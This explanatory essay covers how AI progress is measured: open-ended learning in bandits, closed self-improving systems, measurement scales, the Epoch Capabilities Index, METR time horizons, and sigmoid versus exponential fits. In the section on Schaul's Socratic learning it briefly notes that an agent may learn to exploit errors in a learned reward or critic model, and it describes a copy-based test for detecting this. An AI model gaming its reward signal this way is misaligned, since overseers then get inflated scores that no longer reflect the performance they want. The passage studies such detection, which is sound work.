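An agent can still gain far more information than it can use. For example, if each of 1,000 arms gives a fixed reward between 0 and 1 with infinitely many decimal places, a single pull reveals an infinite amount of information, but the agent can use it only to decide which arm to pull. That decision never requires more than ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, so the average bit-equivalent stays below this limit however long the agent runs.

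Infinitely many arms do not solve the problem if their average payoffs are independent draws from one distribution. After T steps, the agent has tried at most T arms, and the untried ones are interchangeable. Picking the best of T arms requires at most ln T nats of information, which is 13.8 after a million steps and 20.7 after a billion. To count as open-ended, the average would have to grow about a thousandfold over that range.

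Unlimited rewards are not enough either. If an agent knows that arm k in an endless row of numbered arms pays k pounds, it can earn any sum without learning anything, so every bit-equivalent is zero.

### An environment with always more to learn

Zhu and Van Roy construct an environment that does qualify, the "insatiable linear bandit". It works like an endless row of switches, each of which adds a fixed but unknown amount to the reward when it is on. The amounts are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, so about 16 per cent of the switches are worth turning on. At each step, the agent turns on a finite set of switches and sees only the noisy total.

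An agent that knows the first m switches and uses only the good ones earns an average reward of about 0.083m per step. An agent that knows 1,000 switches therefore earns about 83 per step. Zhu and Van Roy prove that each unit of expected reward in this environment requires at least 2 nats of information, so a reward of 83 requires at least 166 nats. The agent can always earn more by learning about more switches.

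Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm for bandit problems, fails here. At each step, it draws a random value for every unknown quantity, using the probabilities that fit the evidence so far, and takes the action that would be best if those values were true. This explores well in a bandit with few arms, because the algorithm soon identifies the bad ones. In this problem, infinitely many switches are always untested, and about 16 per cent of the drawn values are positive, so the algorithm selects infinitely many switches, which the rules forbid.

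Restricting the algorithm to a very large number of switches makes its action legal but leads to large expected losses. With a million untested switches, it would turn on about 159,000, each worth −1 on average, for an expected reward of about −159,000. A small fixed limit avoids such losses but also caps the information needed to choose an action. An agent restricted to the first 100 switches has 2^100 possible actions, and choosing among them never requires more than about 69 nats.

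Zhu and Van Roy solve this problem by raising the limit gradually. They divide time into periods of 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on, and during each period Thompson sampling considers a number of switches equal to a small fixed fraction of the period's length. This gives the agent time to learn about most of these switches before it considers more. They prove that the agent's total expected reward grows at least in proportion to T², so the average bit-equivalent grows in proportion to T. No agent can exceed linear growth in this environment.

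### Reward that flattens while learning continues

The reward in the insatiable bandit has no upper limit, but open-endedness does not depend on that. In a second version, the agent's total x passes through the function 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), so the reward always lies between 0 and 1. Zhu and Van Roy prove this version is also open-ended. Their proof assumes no noise, though they expect it to extend to noisy rewards without much difficulty.

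The proof uses an agent that tests one new switch per step and keeps the good ones. The gap between its expected reward and 1 is at most Ce^(−αt) after t steps, where C is about 4.48 and α is about 0.058. A lower bound gives the information that a reward requires:

B(ρ) ≥ 2 ln(1 / (1 − ρ)) − 2 ln 2

These two formulas give the following figures:

| Steps | Expected reward, at least | Information required, at least |
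|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.987 | 7.3 nats |
| 200 | 0.99996 | 19.0 nats |
| 300 | 0.9999999 | 30.6 nats |

Between steps 100 and 300, the reward can rise by no more than 0.013, which would look like a plateau on an ordinary chart. Over the same steps, the lower bound on required information more than quadruples. So a flat reward curve near its maximum is not evidence that an agent has stopped learning useful things.

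How useful these gains are depends on the task. If the reward were the probability that a control system works on a given day, the step from 0.987 to 0.99996 would cut failures from about one in 76 days to one in 26,000. In a program that recommends films, hardly anyone would notice the same step. The theorem also does not show that learning continues during every plateau. It applies to an environment designed to have more to learn, so a tester who sees a flat curve still has to find out whether the real environment also has more to learn.

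Zhu and Van Roy acknowledge that their definition covers only bandits. In a bandit, actions have no lasting effects and the unknown facts never change, whereas an AI agent that writes software alters the program it will work on next. They also point out that a designer must supply the schedule for raising the limit, which may make the method fragile in practice.

The theory has other limits as a basis for tests. Calculating a bit-equivalent requires a probability distribution over everything the agent does not know, and the minimum over every possible way of choosing an action. Nobody has these for a language model working on ordinary tasks. A finite record also cannot confirm linear growth.

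Jiang and colleagues' objection about breadth still applies to the insatiable bandit, because its agent, like the maze agent, improves forever at a single task. The agent learns about more and more switches, but they are all of the same kind, and knowing about one gives it no information about the next.

Finally, the bit-equivalent measures information but not computation. The rules of Go are fully known, so an agent has no unknown θ to learn, and even perfect play has a bit-equivalent of zero. AlphaZero's bit-equivalent would therefore have stayed at zero however much it improved through self-play. The measure suits agents that learn facts about their surroundings, but not systems that improve by working out what they could already deduce in principle.

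### Whether a closed system can keep improving

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, argues that a system of this second kind could improve with no limit except its resources. His system is closed, meaning that it takes in nothing from outside, and it contains an agent whose outputs influence what it learns from next. An outside observer judges the agent's performance but cannot pass the judgement back in, so the agent must learn from a substitute such as an internal critic or a reward function. When the agent's inputs and outputs are both language, Schaul calls the process Socratic learning.

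He gives three conditions for success:

- Feedback. The internal critic must give enough information to learn from, and must stay in line with what the observer wants.
- Coverage. The agent must keep generating experience across everything the observer cares about, without narrowing or drifting.
- Scale. The system must have enough memory and computing power.

His example is a system that searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. It contains an agent, a proof checker, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and a store of lemmas (intermediate results) that starts empty. The agent earns one point for each new verified proof of a statement in the collection. It can also invent and reuse lemmas, which lets it prove more of the collection over time. The observer checks only whether the system has proved the Riemann hypothesis. That score would stay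 at zero until the system succeeded, even while the number of verified proofs kept rising. The system's description length might barely rise either, although each new proof would be a gain in capability.

Schaul notes that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty with feedback because a program can check a proof. He concludes that no current way of training language models provides adequate feedback for language in general. Predicting the next word is tied to real text, but it is a poor match for later uses and cannot take a model beyond its training data. People's preferences match what people want by definition, but asking for them means the system is no longer closed. A model trained to imitate those preferences can run inside a closed system, but the agent may learn to exploit that model's errors.

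Schaul's proposed remedy is to use many language games, each with fixed rules and a score, such as debates or negotiations. It is easier to design a reliable score for one narrow game than a critic for all of language. He suggests that a critic could judge whether a game is worth playing after the agent has played it for a while, and that the agent could eventually write its own games. He concedes that the choice of games lacks the clear feedback that each game provides, and that whether a stand-in such as the agent's rate of learning would be enough is an open question.

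Schaul calls the conditions necessary, but he also writes that an agent can master any desired capability if they hold. That second claim is close to true by definition, since it is hard to see what could stop an agent that has feedback that never goes wrong, experience of everything that matters and ample resources. The disagreement is over whether a closed system can meet the conditions for long.

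Jiang and colleagues describe a virtual assistant that learns to shop online and finds good deals on Amazon. It visits Amazon more often, so its new training data come mostly from Amazon, which makes it better at using that site and more likely to return. Eventually it stops visiting other shops, even if they are cheaper. Retraining then produces the same model, which collects the same data. The assistant isn't in a closed system, but its data no longer cover other shops because it chooses its own experience. Jiang and colleagues also argue that learning in a simulator with a fixed range of settings will eventually plateau, because the simulator can produce only the kinds of experience it was built for.

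Hughes and colleagues write that an open-ended superhuman AI will have to refine its knowledge "in interaction with a source of evidence". In mathematics, a closed system can contain such a source, because it can include a proof checker. But no internal source can establish whether an untested drug works, unless the answer already follows from what the system was given. Under Zhu and Van Roy's bound, if θ is a fact about the outside world, a closed system's history never contains more information about θ than the system had at the start. The part of its performance that depends on θ therefore cannot keep improving.

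Schaul's framework also suggests a way to test a system said to meet his conditions. At intervals, a tester copies the agent and tests the copy on outside tasks, so that the results cannot influence the original. The tester plots the copy's score beside the system's internal score. If the internal score keeps rising while the copy's score levels off below its maximum, the agent may be exploiting its critic, or its experience may have drifted away from the tasks the observer cares about. To tell which, the tester can have the internal critic mark the copy's answers to the outside tasks. If the critic gives bad answers high marks, the critic is at fault, but if it gives them low marks, the agent has stopped practising what the observer wants.

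## How the choice of scale shapes a growth curve

In the bounded version of the insatiable bandit, the agent's reward flattens just below 1 while the information needed to earn it keeps rising, so one agent has two different growth curves. The same conflict can arise with any measure of progress, because the shape of a curve depends on the units of the vertical axis as well as on the system. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay of 4 August 2026, Gregory Lewis argued that no existing measure of AI capability has units that justify talk of exponential growth or of a slowdown.

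### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, because they don't show how far apart the runners were. On an interval scale, one unit means the same amount everywhere. Warming from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large a change as warming from 20 to 30. But the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as kelvins or minutes, also has a true zero, which makes "twice as much" meaningful.

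A curve is slowing if its gains over equal periods shrink, and levelling off if they shrink towards zero. It is exponential if its gains grow by a constant factor. All three descriptions compare the sizes of gains, so they need at least an interval scale. The claim that something doubles every year needs a ratio scale. If you add 10 to the readings 1, 2, 4 and 8, the gains still double but the readings don't.

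Suppose a system's capability, x, rises by one unit a year, and two other testers report 1 − e^(−x) and e^x instead:

| Year | x | 1 − e^(−x) | e^x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.632 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.865 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.950 | 20.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.982 | 54.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.993 | 148.4 |

Plotting x gives a straight line, e^x gives an exponential curve, and 1 − e^(−x) gives a curve that keeps rising but never reaches 1. All three rank the systems in the same order, so we can't tell from rankings alone which curve is right.

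Some conclusions hold on every scale that ranks the systems in the same order. One is that a later system can do something no earlier one could. Another is that growth has stopped completely, because systems that tie on one of these scales tie on the others. Time lags, such as one laboratory matching another's model eight months later, also stay the same. Conclusions about speed, acceleration or being halfway to a goal depend on the scale.

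In practice, a strong enough compression can also hide which values are higher. Between x = 10 and x = 11, the value of 1 − e^(−x) rises only from 0.99995 to 0.99998, and a test with 1,000 tasks could not detect the difference. A hard cap records every value above some limit as the limit, so real improvements above it appear as ties.

Counting new records doesn't measure the speed of progress. Lewis points out that a company could release one large upgrade or divide it into a hundred small ones. The count would rise by 1 or by 100, but the final model would be the same.

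Even ranking systems requires that they differ mainly along one dimension. The research organisation Epoch AI compared 15 AI benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and found an average rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that every benchmark ranked the models identically. Agreement is much worse when people are included. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* reports that most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on specialist science questions such as GPQA. It reports the opposite pattern for many models, so the two kinds of test rank those models and most people in opposite orders.

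### Percentage scores and Elo ratings

A percentage score must flatten as it approaches 100. If successive models pass 90, 95, 97.5 and 98.75 per cent of the tasks, the gains shrink from 5 points to 1.25, but the failure rate halves every time. Which measure is better depends on what the system is used for. Lewis notes that any success rate above zero could be transformative for a system that looks for scientific breakthroughs.

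The choice of tasks can also stretch or compress parts of the scale. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier essay on the same forum, considers a 20-point jump on FrontierMath, a benchmark that then had 300 mathematics problems. The model could have become much better at mathematics, or it could have learned one technique that solved 60 similar problems. The score is the same in both cases, so a tester has to look at which problems the model solved.

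Elo ratings have no ceiling. Under the formula used for the rock-paper-scissors players, a 100-point lead gives an expected score of 64 per cent, whether the players are beginners or champions. Elo is therefore an interval scale of winning chances, provided that there are no cycles in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A.

The same ratings can give two growth curves, depending on the scale. A player's strength, 10^(rating/400), is on a ratio scale, because doubling it doubles the odds of winning against any opponent. If a player's rating rises linearly by 100 points a year, their strength grows exponentially by 78 per cent a year.

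The size of an Elo gap also depends on how much luck the contest involves. In Lewis's example, Alice is 10 per cent more productive than Bob and they compete for jobs. An employer who can detect differences as small as 1 per cent will nearly always choose Alice, which gives her a large lead in rating. An employer who can detect only differences of 50 per cent or more will choose her little more than half the time, so her lead is small, although neither worker has changed. For the same reason, a model that beats another in 99.9 per cent of programming contests has odds of about 1,000 to 1 but isn't a thousand times better at programming.

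### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, so that harder ones can take over when easier ones reach their ceilings. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, described the method behind it. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α describes how sharply the benchmark separates models. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit the known scores. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

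Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its score on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, from 20 to 80 per cent, but about 13 to do the same on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

The scores do not determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding the same number to every C and D leaves all predictions unchanged, and so does halving every C and D while doubling every α. GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65 in the original study, but for the published index Epoch AI set it at 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. The choice of zero and unit is harmless because shifting and stretching an interval scale does not change the relative sizes of its gaps.

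The curve σ determines those relative sizes. With a logistic curve of slope 1, rises from 50 to 73 per cent, from 73 to 88 and from 88 to 95 each count as one unit of capability. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line clipped at 0 and 100 per cent, on which equal rises in score count as equal gains in capability. Lewis notes that the two fit the data equally well. The logistic curve accounted for 86.4 per cent of the variation in scores and the clipped line for 86.8 per cent, so the data give no reason to prefer one set of relative sizes to the other.

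Lewis considers that choice minor because the overall picture changes little. He is more concerned about the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from its position and slope. If each benchmark could have its own shape, a tester could replace every C with e^C, redraw each curve to match, and get the same predicted scores. Steady growth would then become exponential growth, and only the order of the models would be certain.

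Because the slopes differ across benchmarks, an ECI point also doesn't correspond to a fixed change in the odds of success. A ten-point increase multiplies a model's odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8.2 on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI calls absolute ECI values meaningless but describes the scale as linear, so in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI. Ho and colleagues concede that it is unclear what a capability score of 3 means.

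The original fit suggested that the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was possibly twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but many people had found the later jump less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested that this was because many other models had come out between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or because the data on early models were sparse. Lewis replies that the gaps come from the modelling assumptions, so nobody should expect them to match impressions. Either explanation from Ho and colleagues could be right, but until someone tests them, the claim that equal steps on the scale are equally impressive has little support.

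### Prediction loss

Developers of language models also track prediction loss, the average surprise in bits when a model predicts the next piece of text. Bits have a true zero, so this is a ratio scale for prediction. But no model can eliminate all uncertainty about the next piece of text, so the loss falls towards a floor above zero and its curve flattens.

A tester can subtract the floor from each loss and plot the logarithm of the difference, but the result depends heavily on the estimate of the floor. Suppose four successive models have losses of 3, 2.5, 2.25 and 2.125 bits, and the true floor is 2. The excess loss halves each time, which gives a straight line on a logarithmic axis. If the tester wrongly puts the floor at 2.1, the excess falls from 0.9 to 0.4, 0.15 and 0.025, and progress seems to accelerate sharply.

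A good unit for prediction is not necessarily a good unit for capability. Lewis compares loss with vocabulary size, which is easy to count, but going from 2,000 words to 3,000 is a much bigger step in mastering a language than going from 30,000 to 31,000.

### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress in human working time. Skilled people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, while METR times them. METR then runs each model about eight times on each task, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. The model's chance of success is assumed to follow

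P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

where t is the time people need for the task and h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose h is 60 minutes, α is 0.6 and the logarithms are to base 2. The model then succeeds on 77 per cent of 15-minute tasks, 50 per cent of one-hour tasks and 23 per cent of four-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon is about 12 minutes.

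METR (2026) warns that the horizon is the amount of uninterrupted human labour a model can replace with a 50 per cent success rate, not how long the model can work independently.

Lewis plotted the horizons against the raw score, which is the share of METR's tasks that a model completes. The logarithm of the horizon rose almost in a straight line, with the horizon roughly doubling for every 6 percentage points. This follows from the formula if the suite has about as many tasks between 10 and 20 minutes as between 20 and 40, and so on, because each doubling of h then brings about the same number of additional tasks within reach. If a series of models gains 6 points every six months, its score therefore grows linearly while its horizon in minutes grows exponentially.

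Ho and colleagues found that the horizon was roughly exp(3.69C − 4.58), where C is the ECI score on their original scale. This formula accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Under it, the horizon doubles with each gain of about 0.19 in C, and the gap of 1.05 between GPT-4 and GPT-5 corresponds to a roughly 48-fold increase. The same progress can therefore appear as a straight line on an ECI chart and a steep exponential on a chart of horizons.

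The word "exponential" is ambiguous unless the writer states the scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses the logarithm of the horizon to get an "approximately linear scale". An exponential curve on that scale means the logarithm grows exponentially, so the horizon grows far faster than it would with a constant doubling time.

### The objection to taking the minutes literally

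Lewis gives the example of two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50 per cent horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, has one of 719 minutes. If capability is proportional to minutes, the 426-minute gain exceeds all earlier progress in AI combined. On a logarithmic scale, the gain is about 1.3 doublings, compared with about 8.2 doublings from one minute to 293.

He admits that this may be a cheap shot. Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend, and measurements near the top of METR's suite are very uncertain. On the 80 per cent horizon, the step was only 40 per cent as large as all the growth before it. The method of analysis also affects the measurements. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent, and earlier models' horizons by less. But the argument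 does not depend on these two models, because any quantity that doubles every six months grows more in the latest seven months than in all the time before.

Lewis's explanation is that the time people need may itself rise exponentially with difficulty:

human time ≈ 10^(difficulty of the task − ability of the person)

A problem that takes a doctoral student in mathematics an afternoon might take an amateur many weeks, but few people would say that the student is a hundred times more able. Research on how long people take to answer test questions roughly supports this, because the times are usually distributed symmetrically on a logarithmic axis. If this is right, ability is closer to the logarithm of the horizon, and any test-taker who improves steadily will show exponential growth in minutes because of how people's working time varies with difficulty.

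A task's length also depends on who is timed doing it. METR's own engineers completed tasks from METR's code about ten times faster than the people it hired. If everyone who provided the timings had been twice as fast on every task, all the horizons would halve and the doubling times would stay the same. If they had been faster only on the long tasks, the growth curve would change shape.

### Replies, and the case for money

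Unlike ECI points, minutes have a true zero and a practical meaning. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* lists time horizons among the "natural" metrics, which estimate a real-world quantity directly, and treats plotting them as less of a problem. To an employer who pays by the hour, a model that can replace twice as much work may be worth about twice as much.

The link between steady gains in score and exponential gains in time is partly an empirical result. METR chose tasks that cover a wide range of lengths, so their even spread is partly its own design. But METR also found by measurement that success falls smoothly with the logarithm of human time, which could have turned out otherwise. Lewis accepts that the fit is an empirical result. He disputes only the step from "the horizon is growing exponentially" to "capability is growing exponentially", and the fit is not evidence for or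 against that step.

He suggests that economic value may be the least bad unit, because people already know why they care about money or unemployment. So far, horizons have been only loosely related to value. As the horizon rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, the measured effect on software engineers in METR's studies went from a 20 per cent slowdown to, with many caveats, a 20 per cent speed-up. Revenue lags behind capability, and a short revenue record extrapolates badly. One commenter on the essay noted that if Anthropic's revenue trend continued, its revenue would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

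The history of temperature measurement gives some hope that capability could one day have a proper unit. Early thermometers disagreed between their fixed points because mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, and scientists agreed on a scale only after a long process of using theory and measurement to refine each other. Lewis doubts that agreeing on a scale for AI capability will be as easy, because its measures differ in their basic shape and have few external reference points.

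Even without a good unit of measurement, people can do slightly more than rank things, because they can also compare some of the gaps between them. Democracy has no good unit, for example, but most people would agree that the United States and North Korea are further apart on it than Iceland and the United States. Judgements like this can identify a very large advance in AI but not a modest change in the speed of progress.

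Lewis's argument is convincing against claims about how fast capability in general grows, but much less convincing against claims about a single measure. For example, whether the 50 per cent horizon on METR's tasks doubled between two given dates doesn't depend on which scale is right for capability.

### Reporting a growth curve

Suppose a tester measures a system's time horizon at five equally spaced dates:

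| Test | Horizon in minutes | Gain in minutes | Growth factor | Reading with a cap at 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | – | – | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 3 | 35 | 15 | 1.75 | 35 |
| 4 | 55 | 20 | 1.57 | 55 |
| 5 | 80 | 25 | 1.45 | 60 |

Growth is speeding up in minutes and slowing down on a logarithmic scale. If the longest task takes 60 minutes and the tester reports no horizon beyond it, growth seems to level off abruptly at the end. The only description that fits all three versions is that each system beat every earlier one. The tester should therefore do the following:

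1. State the scale, including the success rate and the version of the test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps version 1.0 separate from version 1.1, which has a larger set of tasks, and a single curve should not mix the two.
2. Justify the unit by saying what one more unit is worth, for example an hour of paid work or one fewer failure a year. Without such a reason, treat the scale as ordinal and report only the order of the systems and what the later ones can newly do.
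3. Redraw the curve before calling it exponential, slowing or level. Take the logarithm of a measure that has no upper limit. For a percentage score, plot the failure rate on a logarithmic axis, which undoes the flattening just below 100. If the description changes, report both versions.

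## Telling a plateau from continued growth in a finite record

Growth that is about to level off can look exactly like growth that will continue, even on a well-chosen scale. The usual model of levelling off is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve also known as a sigmoid. It rises almost exponentially at first, is steepest at its inflection point halfway up, and then flattens towards a ceiling. If K is the ceiling, r the early growth rate and t₀ the time of the inflection, the logistic curve and the exponential with the same start are:

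logistic = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

exponential = K e^(r(t − t₀))

An exponential that matches a logistic curve's early growth is higher than the logistic by a factor of 1 + e^(r(t − t₀)), where r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the time of the logistic's inflection. If r is 1 a year, the exponential doubles about every eight months. It is only 2 per cent higher than the logistic four years before the inflection, 14 per cent higher two years before, and twice as high at the inflection.

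Measurements of AI systems are rarely precise enough to detect such gaps early. METR (2026) put GPT-5's 50 per cent time horizon at 214 minutes, with an interval from 117 to 480 minutes. Its upper end is 2.2 times the estimate, so even the twofold gap at the inflection point falls within the interval.

In practice the curves are harder still to tell apart, because the tester doesn't know r and has to estimate it from the same data. A slightly slower exponential follows the logistic curve more closely, as in this example with a ceiling of 200 minutes:

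| Years from the inflection | Logistic curve | Exponential fitted to years −4 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| −3 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| −2 | 24 | 21 |
| −1 | 54 | 49 |
| 0 | 100 | 114 |
| 1 | 146 | 264 |
| 2 | 176 | 609 |

The fitted exponential grows at a rate of 0.84 a year and stays within 14 per cent of the logistic curve up to the inflection. One year after the inflection it is 80 per cent above the logistic curve, and after two years it is about 3.5 times as high. With an interval as wide as GPT-5's, testing a single model in year 1 would not be enough to tell the curves apart. Testing more models helps, but less than it would if their errors were independent, because all the models are tested on the same tasks and share any errors in the tasks' estimated lengths.

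A logistic curve with a very distant ceiling is practically an exponential, so data from before the inflection can rule out low ceilings but not high ones.

### A sigmoid fitted to METR's time horizons

METR's original study, from 2025, found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It also considered a sigmoid, but placed the inflection far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, disputed this. They took the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025), and fitted the curve

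h = γ σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

where h is the horizon, d is the model's release date, σ is the logistic function and γ is the ceiling. They chose the values of γ, δ₁ and δ₂ that gave the smallest average squared error in h. The inflection fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

Doubling the curve's height at that date gives a rough value for the ceiling, because a logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), posted on the forum LessWrong, lists horizons on METR's original tests of 92 minutes for o3 (April 2025) and 110 minutes for Grok 4 (July 2025). The curve was therefore at about 100 minutes in early June, which puts the ceiling at about 200 minutes.

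Later models went well past the ceiling. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in the same month as the paper, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that the model's horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR then put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. These figures come from version 1.1 of the tests, which gave GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes, compared with 137 minutes in the original version. Raising the ceiling in the same proportion brings it to a little over five hours. That is close to the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, but less than half of that model's central estimate and about a third of the minimum for Mythos Preview.

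Growth did not level off as the sigmoid describes, but Ge and colleagues had not predicted that it would. They called continued exponential growth plausible, and wanted to show that forecasts of it are fragile. They were right about that, since a curve with a ceiling fit the data available at the time.

It is harder to say how much better the sigmoid fitted. Its average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, which corresponds to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. But Ge and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to minimise this error, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Measuring error in minutes gives the newest models nearly all the weight, because a 20 per cent error is less than a minute on a 4-minute horizon but 27 minutes on GPT-5's 137-minute horizon. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, and that they measured every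 error on the same data they used for fitting.

Forecasts that extended the exponential trend were also wrong, but in the other direction, because they were too low. Cotra, who works at METR, extended the long-run trend in January 2026 and got a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours for the end of the year. She raised her own median forecast to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and by March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative. A doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025 gives about 9 hours by May 2026, when METR added Mythos Preview to its chart.

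### Growth as a series of sigmoids

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which progress comes from two technologies. One is the base language model. The other is reasoning, meaning training that teaches a model to work through intermediate steps before it answers, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. In their model

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

where base and reasoning each follow a sigmoid over time, and reasoning counts as zero for models without it. The fit put the inflection for base models at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

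They support this model with a theorem about several technologies whose effects multiply, each following its own sigmoid, with the inflections evenly spaced. With three technologies, growth starts at a rate of about e^(3x), where x is time. It slows to about e^(2x) after the first inflection and e^x after the second, then stops after the third. Growth stays exponential only if new technologies keep arriving.

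The theorem uses a version of the fitted model without the "1 +", in which growth on a logarithmic scale can only slow down. In the fitted model, the "1 +" keeps the reasoning factor near 1 until reasoning starts to improve, so growth can speed up for a while. Of the two, only the fitted model is compatible with an acceleration in 2024.

Neither version can predict the next breakthrough. Ge and colleagues say so themselves, and leave the question to people with knowledge of the field.

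### Testing curves on later data

A fairer way to compare curves is to fit them to the early data and see how well they predict the rest. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 with four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI tried eight curves on each measure. They were a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with at most one bend, and five curves that speed up in different ways. For METR's horizons, the procedure went as follows:

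1. Fit every curve to the models released up to January 2024.
2. Record how far each curve's predictions are from the later results, with most attention to the next six months.
3. Add one more model to the data, fit the curves again and repeat to the end.

On three of the four measures, progress had sped up. The separate lines predicted best, with a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and a trend two to three times as steep afterwards. Several of the accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best.

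The result held when Epoch AI selected the models in other ways. In one check, it filled in daily values between record-setting models so that frequent releases would not count as faster progress. In another, it left out single observations or blocks of them to see whether the ranking of the curves changed.

But none of the eight curves has a ceiling. Two of them, the separate lines and the bent line, can represent a slowdown, but the other six can represent only steady or accelerating growth. The comparison is therefore good evidence about whether progress accelerated, and much weaker evidence about whether it was approaching a limit.

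### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Joining benchmarks into one index can create a bend in the record. Few benchmarks are both easy enough for the models of 2022 and hard enough for those of 2026, so a long record usually combines several. Suppose a system improves by 10 points a year on an old test, scoring 100, 110 and 120 from 2022 to 2024, when a new test replaces it. If only one model has taken both tests, the tester can line up the two scales at that model but can't check that their units are the same size. If the new test's unit is half as large, the index reads 140 in 2025 and 160 in 2026, and the rate of progress seems to double after 2024.

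Epoch AI's results partly support this objection. All three measures that sped up combine several sets of tasks, while WeirdML V2 is a single benchmark and showed no change of pace. However, Epoch AI offers other explanations for the WeirdML result. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on training for such conditions. The WeirdML data also covers only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

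The ECI is less exposed to the problem than the example is, because the original study had about seven benchmark scores per model on average, and these overlaps constrain the relative size of the units. A tester can check for a faulty join by removing one benchmark at a time and seeing whether the bend moves or disappears.

METR's chart has a different weakness at the same point. METR assumes that each doubling of the time people need makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. They replaced this straight-line relationship with a curve that could bend to fit the data, and let tasks from the same family share part of their difficulty.

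The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so a 30-minute task was barely harder for the models than a 2-minute one. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. The new curve also predicted held-out results better than METR's method.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and about 40 minutes for o1, from December 2024. The horizon therefore doubled 3.3 times in 21 months, or once every 6.3 months, and most of this growth fell in the flat stretch. The models' ability to handle difficult tasks probably grew less than these figures suggest.

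The same correction does not explain the growth since then, because the horizon was already above 30 minutes. From o1 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled 4.2 times in 14 months. Even if the true value for Opus 4.6 was at the bottom of its interval, the horizon doubled three times, or once every 4.7 months. If the earlier growth was slower than it looked, the speed-up was larger, though it may have come later than it appears on the chart. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

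The evidence that progress accelerated after reasoning models arrived is therefore fairly good, but it covers a limited range of work. Epoch AI points out that the three measures on which it found acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and developers can train models on the results. Progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks that are harder to check.

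### Plateaus in the test and plateaus in the system

A score can level off because the system has stopped improving or because the test has no hard tasks left. The second happened with FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's collection of mathematics problems. The best score was about 5 per cent at its launch in July 2025. Epoch AI declared it saturated in September 2026, after GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of the problems. Later models can gain at most 2.4 points on that set, however much they improve.

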